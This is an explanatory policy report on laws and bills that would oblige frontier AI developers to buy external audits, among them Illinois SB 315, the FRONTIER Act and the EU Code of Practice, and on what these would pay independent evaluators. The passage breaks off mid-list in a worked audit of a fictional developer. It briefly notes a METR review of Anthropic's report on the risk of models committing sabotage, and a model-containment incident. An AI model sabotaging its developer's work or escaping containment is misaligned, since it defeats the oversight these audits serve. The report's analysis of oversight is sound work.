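# Mandatory external audits of AI models and the income they would give independent evaluators

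## What an external AI audit is and why evaluators want a legal requirement

In an external audit of an AI developer, an outside organisation examines the company's models or safety practices against stated criteria and signs a report. Company accounts, organic food and children's toys all undergo similar checks. The practice is very new for the most capable AI models. Krywko reported in the September 2026 *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

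Developers have mostly accepted outside review only when it suited them. Several 2026 laws and bills would require the largest developers to pay for it. In Illinois, for example, the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Evaluators, the nonprofits and companies that test AI models or review developers' safety practices, have an obvious stake in such laws. (An evaluator that sells this work is an evaluation vendor.) They are few and mostly small. A law that requires a handful of very rich companies to hire evaluators could give them a regular income, but it is not obvious that it would, or that they would still be independent after relying on that income for some years.

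### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Audit mandates apply to frontier developers, the companies that use the most computation to train general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a transparency law of September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. These definitions come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

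Computing power is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead define frontier models by ability, as those that trail the best models by a year or less across a wide range of general benchmarks. They concede that thresholds based on computing power or revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, published the paper alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for independent audits.

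Most of the audits under discussion start from a developer's safety framework, a document setting out how the company identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks. US bills call it a frontier AI framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. They must explain, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, what mitigations they apply when a model reaches those thresholds, how they protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how they use third parties to assess risks and mitigations. SB 53 does not require them to hire third parties. They must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but they can apparently comply by reporting that none were.

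"Catastrophic risk" also has a legal meaning. SB 53, and the version of the Illinois bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage, define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. California's list includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a human hacker uses a model's guidance to carry out the same attack, the definition doesn't cover it, however large the damage, unless the developer chooses to cover that case in its own framework.

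### Evaluation, audit, certification and government testing

Larkfield, a fictional developer, plans to release a new model next month. The model writes code very well and may help people break into computer networks. In its framework, Larkfield promises that if a model can penetrate a well-defended corporate network without human help, the company will block requests for such attacks from ordinary customers and check before release that the block works.

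A **model evaluation** tests what a model can do or tends to do. Larkfield might give an evaluator two weeks of access, and the evaluator might test the model on twenty simulated networks, of which it breaks into six. That result is useful, but it describes one model under one set of conditions, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. The score doesn't show whether six out of twenty crosses Larkfield's threshold, and it has no bearing on whether the company kept its promise about the block.

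An **external audit** starts from what Larkfield promised in its framework. The auditor reads the framework, asks for the internal test results, interviews the people who approved the release and perhaps tries to get round the block. A compliance audit checks whether Larkfield followed its own framework, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to keep risk acceptable. Larkfield could pass the first and fail the second if it followed its framework exactly but set the threshold so high that a model able to break into poorly defended hospitals would not reach it. The evaluator's result of six out of twenty can be evidence in either kind of audit.

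An audit can also cover more than the model on sale. Larkfield's engineers may have used the new model inside the company for months, and the block on customer requests would not stop a thief who copied the weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security, computing hardware and decision-making. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous checking of a developer's claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. In January 2026 they wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, although they counted one review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR had examined a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

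**Certification** gives the developer a status it can show to others. In the usual proposal, the certifier is an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside assessor that a government has licensed or designated. Fathom, which has spent two years developing this model, describes a market of competing licensed verifiers in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Developers opt in, and those that pass earn a "trusted signal" and more legal clarity. Larkfield could show its certificate to a bank that was deciding whether to buy. Fathom likens the verifier's work to a crash test and contrasts it with an audit of a company's paperwork, but an auditor can run tests too. The real difference is that Larkfield would get a reasoned opinion from an audit and a pass from certification.

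**Government testing** means that public officials evaluate the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most auditing to private organisations, with the state accrediting and supervising them. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that a single public auditor would concentrate a great deal of power over AI in one place. The distinction also matters financially to independent evaluators, who earn no audit fee if officials test Larkfield's model themselves.

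Real proposals mix these activities. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, uses "third-party AI assessment" as the umbrella term for all of them and adds proposals to place outsiders within AI companies. These embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises with access close to that of staff. In an earlier report, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) ranked assessors by independence, and the least independent group, the company's own staff, had direct and privileged access. Embedding is meant to give evaluators similar access without making them employees.

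The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal reviewers. It adds that tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants are still notoriously difficult to build.

### The early scholarly case

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued for an organised system of outside auditors before ChatGPT and the current laws, when the systems in question were hiring tools and facial recognition. By then, journalists, academics and campaigners had uncovered some of the worst algorithmic harms, often at legal risk to themselves, while lawmakers were mostly writing rules for audits that companies would commission and control.

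Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes from other fields, from financial statements to nursing homes. They sorted them by five design features:

- how the scheme picks its targets and sets the scope
- how independent the auditor is
- what access and legal protection the auditor has
- what professional standards apply
- what has to happen after the report

They proposed a national incident reporting system and an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US financial auditors.

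Their paper also warns that if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", meaning a company's audit of itself. They reserved "external" for reviewers with no employment or contractual tie to the company. Most of the audits that lawmakers now call independent would fail that test. Other early proposals applied financial auditing methods to AI or called for outside scrutiny of large language models in particular.

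### Outside review by invitation

Before any mandate, outside evaluators reviewed frontier models by invitation. The developer chose the evaluator, set the dates and scope, and could decline to have anyone in. The two sides negotiated a confidential contract each time, and regulators and the public rarely saw its terms. Brundage and colleagues describe how this worked at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any paying customer. Those who got access before release rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days, and the developer might change the model during testing without telling them. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators; Google DeepMind used some but did not name them; Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, wrote of using third-party assessments "where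 appropriate", which lets the developer decide when they are appropriate.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the federal process in the United States was still voluntary in September 2026. Henry Papadatos, who directs the evaluator SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' transparency efforts were good but rested "only" on their goodwill, "and I don't think that's sufficient". Even when developers offer generous access, they set the terms. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators who would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish, but Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material.

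An evaluator in this position has a reason to soften its criticism, because access to the next model depends on good relations with the developer. If it publishes something embarrassing about Larkfield, Larkfield may not give it access again. Brundage and colleagues describe this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise access. They add that the same pressure exists in other industries, and that mandatory audits, standard contract terms and regulatory oversight partly relieve it.

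### From a mandate to steady income

The case that a mandate would support independent evaluators has four premises:

1. A mandate forces developers to buy audits, including developers that would otherwise decline.
2. The purchases recur.
3. The money reaches independent evaluators.
4. Steady income lets those evaluators hire, and makes them less dependent on any one developer's goodwill.

Under the first premise, audits are mandatory, so Larkfield might replace an auditor it disliked but could not go without one. Supporters expect such a mandate to have considerable effects. An August article in Fortune (2026) predicted that under the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, independent verification "would become its own field", with engineers, security researchers, auditors and eventually insurers moving in. Insurers might use the audit reports because they currently have no trusted outside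 basis for judging catastrophic AI risks.

There is a technical reason to repeat audits as well as a commercial one. Developers constantly update their models, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. Under such a law, Larkfield would have to commission several pieces of work from its auditor each year. In Europe, very large online platforms must already undergo external scrutiny every year. A European think tank, interface, cites this precedent in arguing that general-purpose AI models should face external assessment too.

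The third premise holds only if developers, or whoever else chooses the assessors, pick the right sort of organisation. In 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom, the sponsor of a state bill on verification organisations called SB 813, was "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the bill's name at the time for the assessors it would create. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, together with a bill that sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom will have competitors. Curi mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen among the many firms that already evaluate AI systems for clients, whereas METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers.

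The last premise combines a claim about evaluators' size with one about their independence. Brundage and colleagues put the specialist workforce at probably a few hundred full-time staff, including those at government institutes, and philanthropy and payments from developers cover most of the cost. An evaluator with a signed contract for next year's audit can hire staff against that income. The argument about independence is that an evaluator with several customers, all required to buy audits from somebody, could lose Larkfield's business and keep operating. Brundage and colleagues do not ask for a general legal duty. The closest of their eight recommended next steps is that governments should require audits of the AI they buy.

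## Which laws and bills oblige a developer to buy an audit

A mandate gives evaluators customers only if it requires developers to hire them, and few of the 2026 laws and bills on AI auditing do. An Illinois law has this requirement, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would add two federal ones. Most of the others organise auditors, encourage developers to hire them or make developers describe their testing, all of which a developer can comply with without paying an evaluator.

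### Six questions to put to a text

Someone judging a proposal can learn most of what matters from six questions:

1. Does the text oblige the developer to hire someone? The words to look for are "shall retain a third party" or something equally firm.
2. Whom may the developer hire? Some texts accept any competent outsider, others only organisations with a government licence.
3. What does the developer have to buy? It could be a compliance audit, an adequacy assessment or just a model evaluation.
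4. How often must it buy?
5. When does the duty begin, and does that date depend on an event that may never happen?
6. What can the authorities do to a developer that doesn't buy?

Fewer laws and bills oblige a developer to hire an auditor than one might expect, because some that appear to do so only require disclosure. California's SB 53, for instance, requires only a description of any use of third parties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) includes the same item in its list of what a safety framework must describe, but a separate clause three subsections later obliges the developer to hire an auditor. The drafters would hardly have needed that clause if the disclosure item already required this.

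New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also creates no customers for evaluators. An earlier version of the bill required audits, but the final law does not. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the yearly audits that Illinois does. The three state laws are otherwise very similar, and all of them use the term "third party", but only the Illinois law creates a market for evaluators.

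### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later.

The duty falls on large frontier developers, defined by the same thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a research lab inside a big corporation can't avoid the law by earning little itself. The definition applies regardless of where a company is incorporated. Only the previous year's revenue matters, so if Larkfield took in $510 million in 2028 and $490 million in 2029, it would count as large in 2029 but not in 2030.

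Every year, a large developer must hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance" with section 10 of the Act. That section includes the duty to write a safety framework and follow it, but it also covers:

- a yearly review of the framework
- a public report with each new or substantially modified frontier model
- regular summaries, normally every three months, sent to the state's emergency management agency, of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company
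- a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk

An Illinois auditor must therefore check more than whether Larkfield kept the promises in its framework. Under the Act, the auditor does not need a licence but must be competent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. If Larkfield first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have until 1 April to hire an auditor. An evaluator could reasonably expect to sign contracts in early 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, which could arrive many months after the contract is signed. Companies already covered on 1 January 2028 must also have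 their Illinois framework in place that day, so the first auditors will have little history of compliance with the Illinois law to examine.

#### Penalties in Illinois

A developer that fails to have the audit done violates the Act. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If a developer skipped three audits in a row and a court treated each missed year as one violation, it would owe at most $7 million. A company that cared only about money might decide to pay the fine, particularly if a thorough audit cost more. But few companies would want to break a safety law openly, and a developer might face a separate penalty for not publishing an audit report.

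An unfavorable audit carries no penalty by itself. However, the auditor must describe any material deviations from section 10, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework is a separate violation with the same maximum fines. The developer must also send the attorney general a redacted copy of the report. Larkfield would therefore be paying for a report that the state could use as evidence against it, which gives it a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

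The state will also charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the law. That money goes to the emergency management agency and does not pay for audits.

#### A federal audit in place of the Illinois one

Section 17 of the Act allows a developer to comply by following an equivalent federal law instead. The emergency management agency must first designate that law, and one condition for designation is that the law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would also violate Illinois law.

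For evaluators, the clause means that a federal mandate could replace the work Illinois requires instead of adding to it. If Congress required a yearly audit and Illinois accepted it, Larkfield would still buy one audit a year. Section 17 mentions federal "guidance" as well as laws and regulations, but guidance that only recommended voluntary audits would not meet the condition.

#### Support for the Illinois law

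Pritzker presented the law as a substitute for federal action. He told reporters that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, and that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Senator Edly-Allen called the law bipartisan and argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

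OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI companies, have been friendly to state AI safety legislation, but their support for the audit duty in particular is harder to establish. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter on state legislation, reported that OpenAI had endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". However, auditing is the main point on which the three states differ. Anthropic's regional government-affairs lead, James Hartmann, spoke in favour of Illinois proposals that included outside audits, according to the radio station Cities 92.9. But his list of three "reasonable things" left out audits and covered only disclosing safety frameworks, disclosing the findings of safety assessments and reporting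 incidents.

State requirements matter nationally because there are few developers and they sell everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine argued that the three states had set a de facto national standard, since companies will deploy their models in those states and across the country. One state's audit requirement is enough to have a national effect, because a developer that hires an auditor to meet Illinois's requirement will have its whole safety organisation examined, wherever the staff work.

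### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, would require more work from evaluators and set much larger penalties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

#### Large and very large developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as Illinois, 10^26 operations, but unlike Illinois, it adds up gross revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company must reach both figures.

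| Category | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | What it must buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test covers some companies that Illinois misses. Suppose Larkfield earned only $200 million over three years but spent $3 billion of investors' money on training. It would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but would not be covered in Illinois, although its models might be as dangerous as anyone's. Conversely, a retailer with $40 billion in yearly revenue that trained one frontier model and spent $400 million on AI over three years would owe an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

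The 36-month window also makes the list of customers steadier, because one weak year is less likely to remove a company. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could shorten the list by raising the computing and financial thresholds but may not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, considering inflation and changes in the cost of training. If training became cheap enough for companies that spend less than $1 billion to build dangerous models, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those companies.

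Illinois counts companies under direct or indirect control as affiliates, while the federal bill describes only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the federal definition excludes a parent that owns its AI lab directly, so the parent's revenue and spending would not count towards the lab's total. The drafters presumably did not intend that, but it could matter for a lab that earns little outside its parent.

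#### The yearly compliance audit

Section 4(c) obliges every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it followed its own safety framework. Much of the clause matches the Illinois law almost word for word, including the ban on financial interests between the developer and the auditor. The federal audit is narrower because it covers only compliance with the framework, while the Illinois audit covers all of section 10. Illinois may therefore not accept the federal audit as equivalent.

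The duty would start one year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. As in Illinois, the auditor would need no government licence.

#### The six-monthly assessment

Very large developers must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) under section 5. The IVO carries out an "ongoing assessment" of whether the framework, company governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. It decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months.

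Each report leads to more work for the IVO. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will address any recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier report, it must file a supplemental one within seven days. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time, for instance after a serious incident or to check an earlier finding.

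Section 6 makes the duties cumulative, so a very large developer would buy at least three reports a year (one compliance audit and two adequacy assessments). It would also need a signed opinion after each assessment. Sections 4 and 5 do not prevent one organisation from doing both the audit and the assessments, although the conflict-of-interest regulations the bill requires could. The section 5 contract would be unusually attractive to an evaluator because it requires staff to follow the developer all year rather than visit once.

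#### Dates that depend on a licence

Of the two federal duties, only the compliance audit has a start date that depends directly on enactment. The assessment duty would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as very large, whichever is later.

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, large developers would have to hire compliance auditors by 1 March 2028. The Under Secretary would have to issue licensing regulations by 28 August 2027, but the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. If an organisation received that licence on 1 January 2028, very large developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029. The assessment duty would begin later if the Under Secretary was slow to grant a licence, and would never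 begin if no organisation qualified.

The delay is sensible because a developer cannot hire a licensed assessor before one exists. But an evaluator would have to hire the staff and develop the methods needed for a licence application before any developer was obliged to pay for them. To protect the mandate from administrative delay, a drafter could add a final date after which developers must hire an unlicensed assessor if no licensed one is available.

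#### Penalties in the federal bill

A developer that failed to hire a compliance auditor or an IVO would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The maximum is about $365 million a year for each duty, compared with $1 million for a first missed audit in Illinois. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general could do the same if they opted in to the scheme, which reduces the risk that an unsympathetic administration would leave the law unenforced. Courts would rarely impose the maximum, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the likely price of an audit.

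These sanctions apply to refusing an assessment, obstructing it or misreporting its results. A poor result carries no automatic fine. The developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations, but section 5 does not expressly require it to carry them out. The licensing regulations may specify when corrective action is mandatory. If the IVO finds that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model.

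### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan had first released a broader text, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It already proposed verification twice a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) has one section on audits and assessments by IVOs and another on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face semi-annual audits.

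The audits drew less attention than the three-year freeze on state laws. Tech Times reported a revolt involving labour unions and consumer advocates, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's frontier rules closely tracked the laws of California and New York and the Illinois bill, which Pritzker had not yet signed.

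The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft. According to a press statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional announcements, the July bill keeps the draft's Commerce Department provisions and narrows its preemption of state law. The bill also keeps the six-month interval, as the minimum frequency for IVO reports.

#### Supporters and critics

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Obernolte wants the bill to set clear national rules that protect people from catastrophic risk without holding back American innovation, and that Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, likes its focus on a handful of companies. According to a summary from the lawmakers, uniform standards would also avoid a patchwork of state regulation. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, supports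 the bill too.

AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, was concerned about the June draft but strongly praised the July bill. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases, citing its auditing provisions and narrower preemption, but still wanted improvements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in its July statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

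#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on 23 July. *US HB9925* (2026), the bill's entry in the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and gives the bill's status in September as pending. One of the six, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

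The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Smith (2026) suggests in the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but would not end the patchwork of state laws. An evaluator planning its budget should treat the federal income as possible and the Illinois income as likely.

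### Texts that organise auditors without creating customers

California has done the most to organise the supply of auditors. Newsom signed SB 813, on verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a registry of auditors, on 9 September 2026, but neither obliges a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Virginia's HB 797 also addresses the supply of auditors without obliging developers to hire one.

SB 813 could still produce some income, because developers may decide that the commercial and legal benefits of verification are worth paying for. Larkfield could also decide against it because of the price or the chance of failing. The developers with the weakest safeguards, whom a mandate most needs to cover, have the least reason to apply. A registry helps auditors even less financially, because it makes them easier to find but doesn't give anyone a reason to look for them.

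The White House framework is voluntary, so it does not guarantee evaluators any sales either. It would not count under the Illinois equivalence clause, which covers only federal texts that require audits. Companies may take part for other reasons, such as good relations with the government, but they can withdraw.

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which has no legal force at present. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026, while the company was circulating it in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Dropping the licence would open the market to more evaluators and remove the delay built into section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, but also remove the government's check on who may do the work.

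### The European Code of Practice

The European Union comes closer to obliging developers to buy audits, through a voluntary code. The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries this risk.

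Signatories promise that qualified, independent external evaluators will test such models for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. This is a commitment to obtain model evaluations, not a full external audit, and it follows the risk assessment of each model instead of a yearly calendar. It also has two exceptions:

- The developer can do without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the Code's risk assessment, for the risk in question.
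- The developer can proceed without them if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The developer must then take account of the extra uncertainty.

Both exceptions could take a lot of work away from evaluators. Developers release many models that differ only modestly from the last one, and some of those may qualify as similarly safe. The exception for a failed search matters most when evaluators are scarce. If every qualified organisation is fully booked, Larkfield can lawfully release its model without hiring one. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit has no such exception.

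The Code has no fines of its own. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, this power starts in August 2026. The fines are for breaking the Act, which requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not require them to use outside evaluators. A company that refuses to sign the Code can try to show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the external evaluation duty, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

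### Comparison of the texts

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Qualifying" means first meeting the financial and computing thresholds.

| Text and status | Must a developer buy? | From whom | What | How often | From when | Maximum penalty for not buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, if large | Competent, independent third party | Audit of compliance with section 10 of the Act | Yearly | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
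| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) (bill, not passed) | Yes, if large | Competent, independent third party | Audit of compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later | $1 million per day |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill, not passed) | Yes, if very large | Licensed IVO | Adequacy assessment | At least every six months | One year after the first licence to an IVO with capacity, or 90 days after qualifying if later | $1 million per day |
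| Great American AI Act (draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act) | Yes | IVO | Audits and assessments | Every six months | None: never introduced in this form | None in force |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (laws) | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws); Virginia HB 797 | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| White House framework (voluntary) | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's proposal (company draft) | Nobody at present | Evaluators without a licence | – | – | – | None in force |
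| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Signatories only, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Model evaluation | With each model's risk assessment | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act from August 2026 | None under the Code; AI Act fines of 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaches of the Act |

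## What the audit must establish

Illinois requires an audit of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks. For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would add an assessment of whether those frameworks are adequate, since a developer can comply fully with a bad one. Anyone drafting a mandate has to decide whether auditors must assess compliance, adequacy or both, and whether anyone is able to do that yet.

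### Compliance, adequacy and model behaviour

Compliance audits, adequacy assessments and model evaluations use different evidence. A compliance auditor relies mostly on records and interviews, and can often reach a definite answer. An adequacy assessor also needs a standard from outside the company, such as a legal test of how much risk is tolerable. A model evaluation produces a score, which the auditor or assessor then has to compare with a threshold.

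The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it, and the developer's framework sets the threshold at an increase of 20 percentage points. The 15-point increase is below the threshold, and a compliance auditor could only check that the company ran the test properly and calculated the increase correctly. An adequacy assessor would ask why the threshold is 20 points, and whether a trained biologist might gain more from the model than a novice.

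Findings on compliance and risk can also differ at real companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An auditor who looked only at the level of risk could have missed this possible crossing.

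An audit mandate may achieve very little if the question auditors must answer is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### How the FRONTIER Act separates the two questions

Under section 4(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the compliance auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, but does not have to consider whether the framework itself is adequate. The report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend any needed improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to implement it. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

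Under section 5, the IVO tests whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both.

This is a cost-benefit test with no fixed limit on risk. Suppose Larkfield's model would bring benefits worth $4 billion a year and has a 2% chance each year of contributing to a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × $100 billion, or $2 billion a year, so the model passes if the assessor only compares expected values. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $5 billion a year and the model fails. A model with twice the benefits could carry twice the risk and still pass.

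The bill doesn't tell assessors to use expected values or explain how to compare deaths with economic benefits. An IVO with expertise in computer security might know very little about the economic value of a coding model. It might get most of its information about the benefits from the developer, which has a reason to overstate them.

The Under Secretary would fill some of these gaps by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Each organisation that applies for a licence must submit a plan naming the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. In practice, IVOs would therefore set much of the standard through their plans, and two IVOs could hold Larkfield to different standards.

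An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the models fell short because the developer did not make it. This would give assessors a reason to recommend corrections when in doubt.

The two duties overlap a little. After each assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's view on whether the developer followed its framework, so the IVO must also examine compliance. The bill has no separate section on model tests, but the framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess whether models will exceed its thresholds.

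### A weak threshold at Larkfield

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and Larkfield has grown into a very large developer. In its framework, Larkfield promises to test each model before release on twenty well-defended simulated corporate networks. If the model breaks into ten or more without human help, Larkfield must block ordinary customers' requests for such attacks. The new model breaks into six, so Larkfield releases it without the block.

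#### What the compliance auditor does

1. The auditor turns the framework into a list of promises that someone can check, such as testing before release and having the head of safety approve the result.
2. For each promise, the auditor collects dated records, including the test logs, the approval and the version number of the model that Larkfield released.
3. The auditor compares the records with one another and discovers that Larkfield retrained the model slightly four days after the test without repeating it.
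4. The auditor interviews the engineers and the head of safety, and asks whether the head of safety could really have delayed the release.
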